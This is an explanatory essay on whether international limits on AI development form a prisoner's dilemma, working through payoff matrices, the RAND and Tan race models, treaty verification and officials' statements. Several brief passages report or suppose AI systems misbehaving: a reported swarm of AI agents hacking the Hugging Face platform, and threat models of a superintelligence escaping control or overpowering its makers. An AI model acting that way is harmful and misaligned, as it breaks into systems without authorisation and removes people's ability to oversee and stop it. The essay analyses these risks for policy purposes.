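# International AI cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma, and whether interdependence removes the incentive to defect

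## The prisoner's dilemma and what defection means in AI

Many writers on AI policy argue that states cannot keep to a joint limit on AI development, because each state would gain by breaking the limit whatever the others did. Others reply that states now depend on one another too heavily to gain from breaking it. Both sides use the prisoner's dilemma, a model from game theory, and much of their disagreement is about whether it applies to AI.

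Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its simplest model of AI development, two states each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A state *cooperates*, or shows restraint, when it agrees to a joint limit on AI development and keeps to it. It *defects*, or races, when it refuses the limit, or breaks it openly or in secret, to get ahead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue against the sceptics' claim that states might all be better off under a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically relevant work), yet each would have reason to keep building it.

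### The dilemma in numbers

The prisoner's dilemma dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the RAND Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker then added the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they are convicted but get early parole. Both serve a token sentence on a minor charge if neither confesses.

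Here, two states replace the robbers, and restraint replaces silence. In each box below, the first number is State A's payoff and the second is State B's. Higher numbers are better.

| | State B shows restraint | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters. T, the temptation, is what a state gets by racing while the other holds back (5). R, the reward, is what each gets when both hold back (3). P, the punishment, is what each gets when both race (1). S, the sucker's payoff, is what a state gets by holding back while the other races (0).

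If State B shows restraint, State A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, so game theorists call it A's *dominant* strategy. B faces the same payoffs and also races, so each state gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had shown restraint.

Mutual racing is also the game's only *equilibrium*, meaning a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. A state that stops racing while the other continues sees its payoff drop from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing. Other games can have more than one equilibrium. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would each rather sit together than apart. Both going to the first shop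 is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second.

The argument requires only that each state know its own payoffs; neither has to be hostile or confused about the other's wishes. A promise does not help, because even if A believes B's promise of restraint, A's best reply is still to race. Letting one side go first does not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's example of two farmers who would both profit by helping with each other's harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens first expects no help in return for a promise, since the neighbour has no reason to believe it, and both lose their harvests. A court could enforce the bargain within a country, but no authority stands above states to hold them to their word, as Oye (1985) stresses in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. This reasoning applies to a game played once, and it changes when states meet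 repeatedly because they can answer a breach later.

### Four games from four payoffs

Racing is the better choice against a state that holds back because T is greater than R, and against a state that races because P is greater than S. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, calls the first difference (T − R) "greed" and the second (P − S) "fear". The terms refer only to payoffs, not to anyone's feelings. In the matrix above, greed is 2 and fear is 1.

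What happens if one of these comparisons runs the other way? Leave everything else alone: both states still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, and each still does better when the other holds back. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* counts these among the conditions that define a whole family of games. Only the two comparisons remain open, and two comparisons that can each go either way make four games. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, a paper on the management of shared resources, gets from one to another by swapping payoffs. Using the same four numbers throughout:

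| Game | T | R | P | S | Order | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | T > R > P > S | Both race |
| Trust dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | R > T > P > S | Both show restraint; or both race |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | T > R > S > P | One races and the other shows restraint, either way round |
| Harmony | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | R > T > S > P | Both show restraint |

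Swapping the top two payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma gives the *trust dilemma*, which many papers call a stag hunt or an assurance game. Hunters can bring down a stag only together, but any of them can leave to catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the others do, and to catch a rabbit if they don't. In AI, a state would keep to the limit if it were sure its rival was doing the same, but would race if it thought its rival was racing. Going first does solve this game, because if one side visibly holds back, the other's best reply is to hold back too.

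Oye writes that only the order of the payoffs matters in a game played once. That is right for the prisoner's dilemma, where racing stays dominant whether T is 500 or 3.1. It seems too strong for the trust dilemma, where the sizes of the payoffs determine how confident a state must be that the other will show restraint. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability *p*, the numbers in the table give A an average of 5*p* from restraint and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so restraint is better when *p* is above one third. If holding back alone would be a disaster, so that S is −5 instead of 0, the order of the payoffs and the equilibria stay the same, but *p* must be above three quarters. Two governments could both want the limit, both know that the other wants it, and still race because neither is 75 per cent sure that the other will show restraint.

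*Chicken* comes from swapping the bottom two payoffs instead. Two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. If a mutual AI race were worse for each state than letting its rival win, a state certain that its rival would race would hold back and accept second place. Each state would therefore have a motive to convince the other that it would race no matter what.

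Making both swaps turns the game into *harmony*. Restraint is now the dominant strategy, so a state would hold back even if it knew the other was racing. Oye's example is an economist who thinks free trade benefits a country even when its partners impose tariffs. A world of such economists would need no trade treaties, just as two states in a harmony game would need no AI treaty.

All four games assume that each state prefers both stopping to both racing, which may be false. A government that sees large benefits and little danger in AI could prefer an open race to any limit, and then it has no common interest to betray. Oye calls this deadlock and cites a warning from another political scientist, Harrison Wagner, that analysts who see conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties missed a deal that both wanted.

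### What "an incentive to defect" asserts

The claim that states have an incentive to defect from an AI limit, whatever the others do, means that T exceeds R and P exceeds S. The dispute is over which of the four games states are playing, and pointing out that they are selfish cannot settle it, because they are equally selfish in all four.

To remove the incentive to defect, *interdependence*, a relation in which what happens to one side affects the other, would have to make restraint the better choice whether the rival races or not. Suppose that racing against a restrained rival set off a rupture in trade that lowered the racer's payoff by 3 points. In the first matrix, T would fall from 5 to 2, below R, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. But P would still exceed S, so a state that expected its rival to race would still race. Bruns counts two swaps for each player between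 the prisoner's dilemma and harmony, and an argument that removes greed but leaves fear in place accounts for only one of them.

The two states may also rank the outcomes differently. If A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B has those of the trust dilemma, A races whatever B does. B knows this, so it races too. One state with a dominant reason to race is therefore enough to defeat a limit that the other would have preferred to keep. If B instead has the payoffs of chicken, A still races but B does not, and A gets 5 to B's 1. Bruns calls this combination "Called Bluff".

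Questions about AI need not all have the same game structure. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races to build more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This classification was made for testing models and is not a finding about governments, but it is a useful caution against treating AI as a single game.

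### What cooperation could consist of

The most detailed proposal for a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty limiting the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ceiling is low, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about four times as much computation to train. People could keep using existing models.

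A cap on computation does not by itself stop AI progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, so their draft also restricts some research. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies how such a treaty might end. Finke assumes a similar cap, but one that would rise in steps as the signatories met agreed conditions, and accepts that AI would keep improving under it. The two designs require very different sacrifices, so a state might have reason to break one and keep the other.

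Either approach would involve inspection. Scher and colleagues want governments to locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored buildings. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose shifting part of the work to the chip by adding a second processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip has done and commit it to rules about what it will do. The same device could support a milder agreement, in which states keep developing AI but show one another that their data centres follow common safety rules. Shared safety tests would also fit this milder agreement. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports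 growing calls for independent evaluations and common global standards after a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

The least demanding form of cooperation is the incident notice, in which one government warns the other that an AI system has done something dangerous. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for this after their leaders' summit in September 2026, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested a likely trigger: an autonomous agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without authorisation. Sending a notice causes a government some embarrassment and may reveal secrets, but it does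 little to weaken its position in the AI race. A working incident channel is therefore weak evidence that the two states would keep to a cap on training.

### Refusing, leaving and cheating

"Defection" covers three acts that a treaty has to meet in different ways.

A state can refuse to join an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused and China did not, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Inspections cover only members, so the draft treaty relies on other measures against states that don't join. It starts with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then moves to sanctions and, if those fail, to stronger action to disrupt the work.

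Many treaties let a member leave openly. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons lets a member withdraw if it discloses the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea used this clause, though Finke notes that the United Nations does not regard the withdrawal as legitimate. For an AI treaty, Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider acquired enough chips to match the leaders and began to build, a member that gave notice at once would be free of the treaty's limit by the time the outsider was ready. However, a member that simply wanted to get ahead could use the same exit, and its partners would have only four months to prepare.

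A state can also stay in an agreement and cheat. Under the scheme Aarne and Petrie propose, a government could corrupt the factory that makes the guarantee processors, divert chips to a hidden data centre, or tamper with devices inside a known one. It could also manufacture or stockpile powerful chips that lack the guarantee processors. Research is harder to monitor than hardware, so Scher and colleagues resort to interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to monitor it.

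The three acts lead to different payoffs. A state gets T only while its rival holds back. If it refuses to join, the rival can see this and decline to restrain itself, which leaves both with P. If it leaves openly, it gets a head start, but only until the rival also stops holding back. If it cheats in secret, it can keep getting T until someone notices. The temptation in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore mainly to cheat in secret. But leaving openly is also tempting if the *first-mover advantage*, what a state gains by developing the decisive AI system before its rival, is so large that a head start of a few months decides the outcome.

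### The players

Most models of the problem have two players, the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues defend this choice because the computing power and talent that superintelligence would require are heavily concentrated in the two countries. The Straits Times describes them as the makers of the world's most powerful AI models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts with a council of these two states and adds others later.

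Companies also compete within each country, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China. Like a state, a company may think the race is dangerous and still see no point in stopping alone. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has said he takes part because he believes the race would happen without him. Unlike states, however, companies in the same country are subject to a government that can impose one rule on all of them and punish any company that breaks it.

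That power justifies treating a country as a single player, but it has limits. Triolo points out that before Washington and Beijing can notify each other of serious incidents, each needs a domestic system that makes its companies report them. The same applies to a cap on training. A government that cannot monitor its laboratories may sign the cap in good faith and still breach it, and its rival would struggle to distinguish that from cheating by the state.

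## The case that defection pays

People who expect AI agreements to fail have made several arguments, in mathematical models and in speeches, that racing would be the better choice whatever a rival does.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, was the first formal model of an AI race. In the model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind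 who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Taking less care raises a team's chance of winning but makes its victory more dangerous, and in equilibrium these two effects balance. When nobody knows how able any team is, including their own, each team's level of care is μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, *n* is the number of teams, and μ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If there are two teams and *e* and μ are both 1, each team takes care of 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both took full care. Halving the enmity brings both teams up to full care and removes the danger. Raising the number of teams to five, with *e* still at 1, increases the chance of disaster to 80 per cent.

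The risk rises when teams know more about ability. In the two-team example, it goes from 50 to 67 per cent if each team knows its own ability, or if every team knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Adding teams usually increases the danger too. But more teams make the race safer when each knows only its own ability and ability matters a good deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

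The finding about knowledge is a smaller problem for treaties than it seems, because it concerns what teams know about one another's ability, while treaty inspectors would check conduct. But an inspector who counts a rival's chips learns something about both.

### The RAND model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, every team races and chooses only how carefully. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give two countries a choice between two speeds and work out exactly when that choice is a prisoner's dilemma. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country can show restraint by developing AGI at a baseline pace, or race by moving resources away from reducing risk to speed up development. The countries choose once and at the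 same time. Exactly one of them gets to AGI first whatever they choose, so the model fits a limit on speed better than an outright ban.

It has four quantities:

- *A* is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which adopts the technology later.
- *x* is the probability that a restrained country still comes first against a racing one. It lies between 0 and 0.5.
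- *c* is the cost of the added danger from racing, which both countries pay if either one races. It covers loss of control (an AI system acting against human interests in a way people can no longer stop), misuse to make weapons, and conflict between great powers.

Two countries moving at the same speed each have an even chance of coming first. If only one races, it comes first with probability 1 − *x*. The expected payoffs to the country choosing the row are:

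| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Shows restraint** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Races** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Start with a rival that shows restraint. Subtracting the upper box from the lower one in that column gives the gain from racing:

(1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* − (0.5*A* + 0.5*B*) = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*

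The gain is positive, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. The first bracket is how much racing raises a country's probability of winning, and the second is how much better winning is than losing. Their product is the expected benefit of racing, which the country weighs against the danger it creates, *c*.

If the rival races, the same subtraction in the right-hand column gives (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The *c* drops out because one racer is enough to cause the full loss. A country that holds back still suffers that loss and is less likely to come first than if it had raced.

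Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. The expected prize is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6.

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| T (race against restraint) | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| R (both show restraint) | 6 | 6 |
| P (both race) | 5 | 4 |
| S (restraint against racing) | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |

Doubling the danger lowers "greed" (T − R) from 0.6 to −0.4. "Fear" (P − S) is 1.6 in both columns, and it would still be 1.6 if *c* were 100. A country certain that its rival will race would then get −94 by racing and −95.6 by holding back, so it would race.

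That last case depends on the country being certain that its rival will race. If it instead thinks the rival will show restraint with probability *p*, the payoffs above make restraint the better choice when *p* is greater than 1.6/*c*. At *c* = 2, the country must be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will show restraint, but at *c* = 10 it need only be more than 16 per cent sure. A very large danger therefore makes a country much more willing to hold back when it is unsure what its rival will do, though it still has no reason to hold back if it knows the rival will race.

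Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that a second racer adds no danger. The conclusion that racing is the better response to a racer depends on this assumption. Suppose that one racer lowers both countries' payoffs by 1 and a second lowers them by 2 more. Mutual racing then gives each country 3, less than the 3.4 it would get by holding back while the other races, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of chicken. If the first racer lowers payoffs by 2 and the second by another 2, restraint is better whatever the other country does, and the game is called harmony. Whether two reckless projects are much more dangerous than one is a factual question. They plausibly are, since more systems could escape control and each laboratory is under pressure from a close competitor.

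### A danger that cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds what may be the strongest case for racing on the same cancellation. The model starts late, when two states are close to AGI and each must decide whether to deploy first. Call the prize *V*, the cost of deploying *I*, and the follower's share of the prize *s*. The AGI is aligned (it behaves as its makers intend) with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The two payoffs are:

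Leader: (1 − *s*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *s*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when they are compared. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2*s*)π*V* is greater than *I*.

If the prize is 10, deployment costs 1, the follower gets nothing, and there is an even chance of a catastrophe worth −20 to each state, then leading is worth 5 − 10 − 1, or −6, and following is worth −10. A state that expects its rival to deploy will go first, even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens, here 2 to 22, the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the range would run from 2 to 202, so a greater danger widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss. In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that holds its fire can expect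 to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

Mutual distrust over safety strengthens the effect. If each state puts its own chance of building an aligned AGI at 60 per cent and its rival's at 40 per cent, leading is worth −3 and following −12, so the advantage of going first grows from 4 to 9. Tan calls the part of this advantage that increases with *D* the "saviour premium". The people most afraid of AI could therefore have the most reason to hurry, if they trust themselves more than their competitors. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI.

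However, Tan compares only going first with going second. A treaty would offer a third outcome, in which neither state deploys until the technology is safer. If that outcome is worth 0 to each state for now, a state that deploys while its rival waits goes from 0 to −6. Deploying against a waiting rival leaves a state worse off throughout the suicide region, because Tan defines that region as the range in which deployment has a negative expected value. Two states in that region are therefore in a trust dilemma, where each state's only reason to deploy is fear that the other will.

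Tan answers that the race has already started, so a state should take its rival's acceleration as given. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) deny in *Against racing to AGI* that any actor is certain to race.

### Sabotage

A state can also try to hold its rival back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma where the hostile option is sabotage. Economic growth is highest when both cooperate, but if the game is played only once, the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

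Root then makes the game more realistic by adding, in steps, "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable, which is surprising for repeated play because it often helps cooperation. Conditions for cooperation appear only in the last extension, where the risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation build up over time. Root agrees with Abraham and colleagues that a danger both countries share can change the game.

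The benefit of sabotage must depend on how well it works and how the victim responds. If an attack on a data centre delayed the rival by a month and started a war, few governments would consider it the dominant choice. Michael Mazarr, also writing for RAND, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

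### The argument as officials make it

In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, replied that China had "already rejected" slowing down. He argued that the United States could check whether the Soviet Union kept an agreement, but with AI "we don't have trust and we can't verify". The remarks appear in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Sacks also predicted that China would "race ahead" during an American pause, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

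Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further that month, saying, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. In the RAND model's terms, he was claiming that *A* − *B* is enormous.

Some commentators in China reason the same way. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, said that China is pushing to lead in AI because it would never let any country dominate the field. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports this alongside Bessent's insistence that America cannot pause because China won't. Each side justifies its own racing by pointing to the other's, and both could be sincere.

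Sacks's complaint about verification is odd if the game is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because a state would then race even if it could see its rival holding back. Verification matters in a trust dilemma, or when a state can respond to a breach it detects. Sacks seems to think some bargains are worth having. In a May 2026 interview, before an earlier summit, he said the two countries might have common interests in AI, though only limited ones, and cited their 2024 agreement to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*).

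Sacks also told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" and that companies could manage the risks. This is a separate objection, and it comes close to deadlock. In the RAND model, when *c* is zero, mutual restraint is worth exactly as much as mutual racing, so neither side gains from an agreement. Better inspection would not persuade someone who sees no danger, though it might persuade someone who worries only about cheating.

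Chinese statements are more open to cooperation than "already rejected" suggests. The Associated Press quotes Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, as saying that the need for cooperation is growing. A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that its safety rules bound its own companies. That condition could be a sincere offer to cooperate once the United States has acted, or an excuse for delay.

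Technology executives helped spread the argument in Washington. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes this and similar efforts. Testimony from executives who profit from a race is weak evidence that a race is unavoidable, though they may still be right about it.

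### Companies under the same pressure

The argument applies to both companies and countries. Bharath Reddy, an Indian policy analyst, points out in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* that competition with their peers prevents companies from slowing down and countries from imposing restraints.

By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to support an international means of slowing AI development. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

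In February, for example, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise never to train a model without adequate safety guarantees in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted on the website Frontier Voices). Anthropic had tried restraint, then switched to what is the best reply to a racer in the RAND model.

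Sacks accepts this logic for states and rejects it for companies. In a post that appears in The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*, Sacks told the laboratories to "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission to slow down. The two positions may be consistent, because companies answer to courts. Sacks mentions product liability, under which a careless company pays for the harm it does. Tan finds that such liability can stop the race, because a cost that falls only on the leader no longer cancels out. In the two-player model, the liability must reach 2*D*, the full loss to both sides. No company could pay for a catastrophe on that scale, and there might be no court left to order payment. Tan concedes that liability would be hard to enforce afterwards but argues that the prospect of it would still deter a developer who cannot tell in advance how bad a failure would be.

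Companies may not be in a prisoner's dilemma either. An article in Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as saying it expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do so. If the company means this, it has the payoffs of a trust dilemma. It has not yet had to keep the promise, because its competitors have not met the condition. Antitrust law makes the promise hard to test, since companies that agree to hold back a product may look like a cartel. The Lawfare article argues that this legal uncertainty discourages cooperation on safety and that policymakers should offer clearer protection. Sacks suspects that the companies want a cartel.

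Some kinds of restraint don't depend on what competitors do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sorts proposals by who has to take part. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, whether or not other companies followed. But in his plan, limits on the rate of progress require agreement among companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments, and later some coordination with China.

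In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but also says that many recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that other companies copy those practices once they hear why they lost the candidate. If so, restraint helps a company recruit, which lowers both greed and fear. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account. It also seems more convincing as a reason to adopt safety practices than as a reason to slow down, and Amodei still asks for legislation to set the pace.

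A government that imposed one rule on all its AI companies would slow the whole country relative to its rival, so a government that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma with another country has a reason not to resolve the one among its own companies. Trump has argued that regulating AI would help China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that even Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and that he wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips during any slowdown.

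### How much is first place worth?

The case for racing is strongest if coming first is worth far more than coming second. The usual reason for thinking so is that AI may soon do AI research. In the mechanism that IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes, the first group to automate the research builds better systems, which do better research, and its small lead grows until competitors are hopelessly outmatched militarily. The leader could then interfere with its rivals' projects to keep them behind. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI across the industry had begun to help build its successors.

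In June, Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months and said that every month counted (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). A lead of that size has not so far brought the United States close to dominance. The case for defection therefore has to assume that the same lead will be worth much more once the feedback is strong enough. That may be true, but nobody can infer it from the race to date.

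Meanwhile China, the follower, has done fairly well. Chhabra (2025) told the United States Senate that Chinese laboratories stay close behind American ones partly through distillation, or training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others had extracted billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models. The Bloomberg report in The Straits Times describes Chinese models as nearly as powerful as American ones and far cheaper to use.

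Copying raises *B*. In the RAND example, moving *B* from 2 to 6 halves the expected prize to 0.8, and even the smaller danger, *c* = 1, is then enough to create a trust dilemma. If *B* rose above *A*, because the leader paid for the research and suffered the accidents while the follower took the results, restraint would be the better choice even against a racer. Similarly, in Tan's model, if the follower gets 40 per cent of the prize in the example above, leading and following are equally good, and at 50 per cent no prize is large enough to start a race.

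It is hard to hold both that second place is worthless and that the country in second place is cheaply copying the winner's work, unless the two claims refer to different periods. Distillation works on models that outsiders can query. If a state built a decisive system and kept it secret, its rival would have much less to copy, so the present value of *B* may be a poor guide to its value when the stakes are highest.

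### Does speed cost safety?

The prisoner's dilemma also requires racing to be more dangerous than restraint. If AGI were equally risky at any speed, a limit would not improve safety and states would have no reason to want one. Tan assumes that the chance of an aligned system rises with the time spent on research, quickly at first and then more slowly. Tan cites OpenAI's 2024 decision to disband its team working on control of superintelligence as evidence that companies give up safety for speed.

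More time helps only if people can use it. Amodei thinks that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, *c* has grown as the technology has improved.

Carelessness can also slow a racer down. Abraham and colleagues note that minor accidents might provoke a backlash and stall development. OpenAI had to pause its own model training after its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to Axios. If accidents like this raised *x* from 0.3 to 0.45 in the RAND example, the expected prize for racing would fall from 1.6 to 0.4. Tan expects such warnings to fail because they don't reduce the prize for winning. The reaction to the Hugging Face incident gives some support to each view. Amodei cited it as a reason to slow down, while Trump dismissed the wider campaign against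 AI as a conspiracy.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that two countries moving at the same speed are equally likely to come first, which fits the United States and China poorly if one is months ahead. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of coming first at equal speeds, 90 per cent if it alone races, and 60 per cent if only its rival races. With *A* still at 10, *B* at 2 and *c* at 1, breaking a limit raises the leader's expected prize by 0.8. That is less than the danger it creates, so the leader would keep the limit if its rival did. Racing alone doubles the follower's odds from 20 to 40 per cent and raises its expected prize by 1.6. The follower would break the limit whatever the leader did, and a leader that knew this would race as well.

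## The case that defection harms the defector

Many advocates of an AI treaty reply that a state that broke a limit would ruin itself along with everyone else. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, claims that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If so, the game is harmony, in which a state would hold back even if its rival raced. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes the weaker claim that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other faces constraints too. That describes a trust dilemma, in which a state would race if it expected its rival to.

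Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. This could describe either a harmony game or a trust dilemma, because mutual restraint is an equilibrium in both. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that independent auditors could check limits on the development of advanced AI. States in a harmony game would have little use for audits of one another, so the two articles fit a trust dilemma better. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), explicitly choose the trust dilemma and compare AI competition to a stag hunt. But part of the reward for cooperation in their comparison is avoiding mistakes, such as overestimating the other side's threat and escalating in response, and two states could cooperate on that while still racing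 to develop AI.

### How a racer could harm itself

Most arguments for racing assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if both assumptions hold, racing is self-defeating, because a state that races risks losing control of its AI, provoking an attack and destroying its own political system.

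They argue that anyone who expects a superintelligence to win wars should also expect it to be dangerous, though they take no position on how likely people are to lose control of it. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat those of the state that built it. It would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very quickly, since rivals could otherwise keep up. Such fast growth would leave little time to find out whether methods of control that worked on weaker systems still work.

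Racing shortens that time further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Safety tests are also much less useful if competitive pressure keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails one.

Loss of control would harm both states, whichever of them had raced, so in the RAND model it can remove greed but not fear.

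A racer could also provoke an attack. A state's nuclear weapons deter enemies only if it can still strike back after being hit. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence might take away that ability, China or Russia could rationally see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack data centres and chip factories before the Americans finished, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which states that fell behind regularly used military force.

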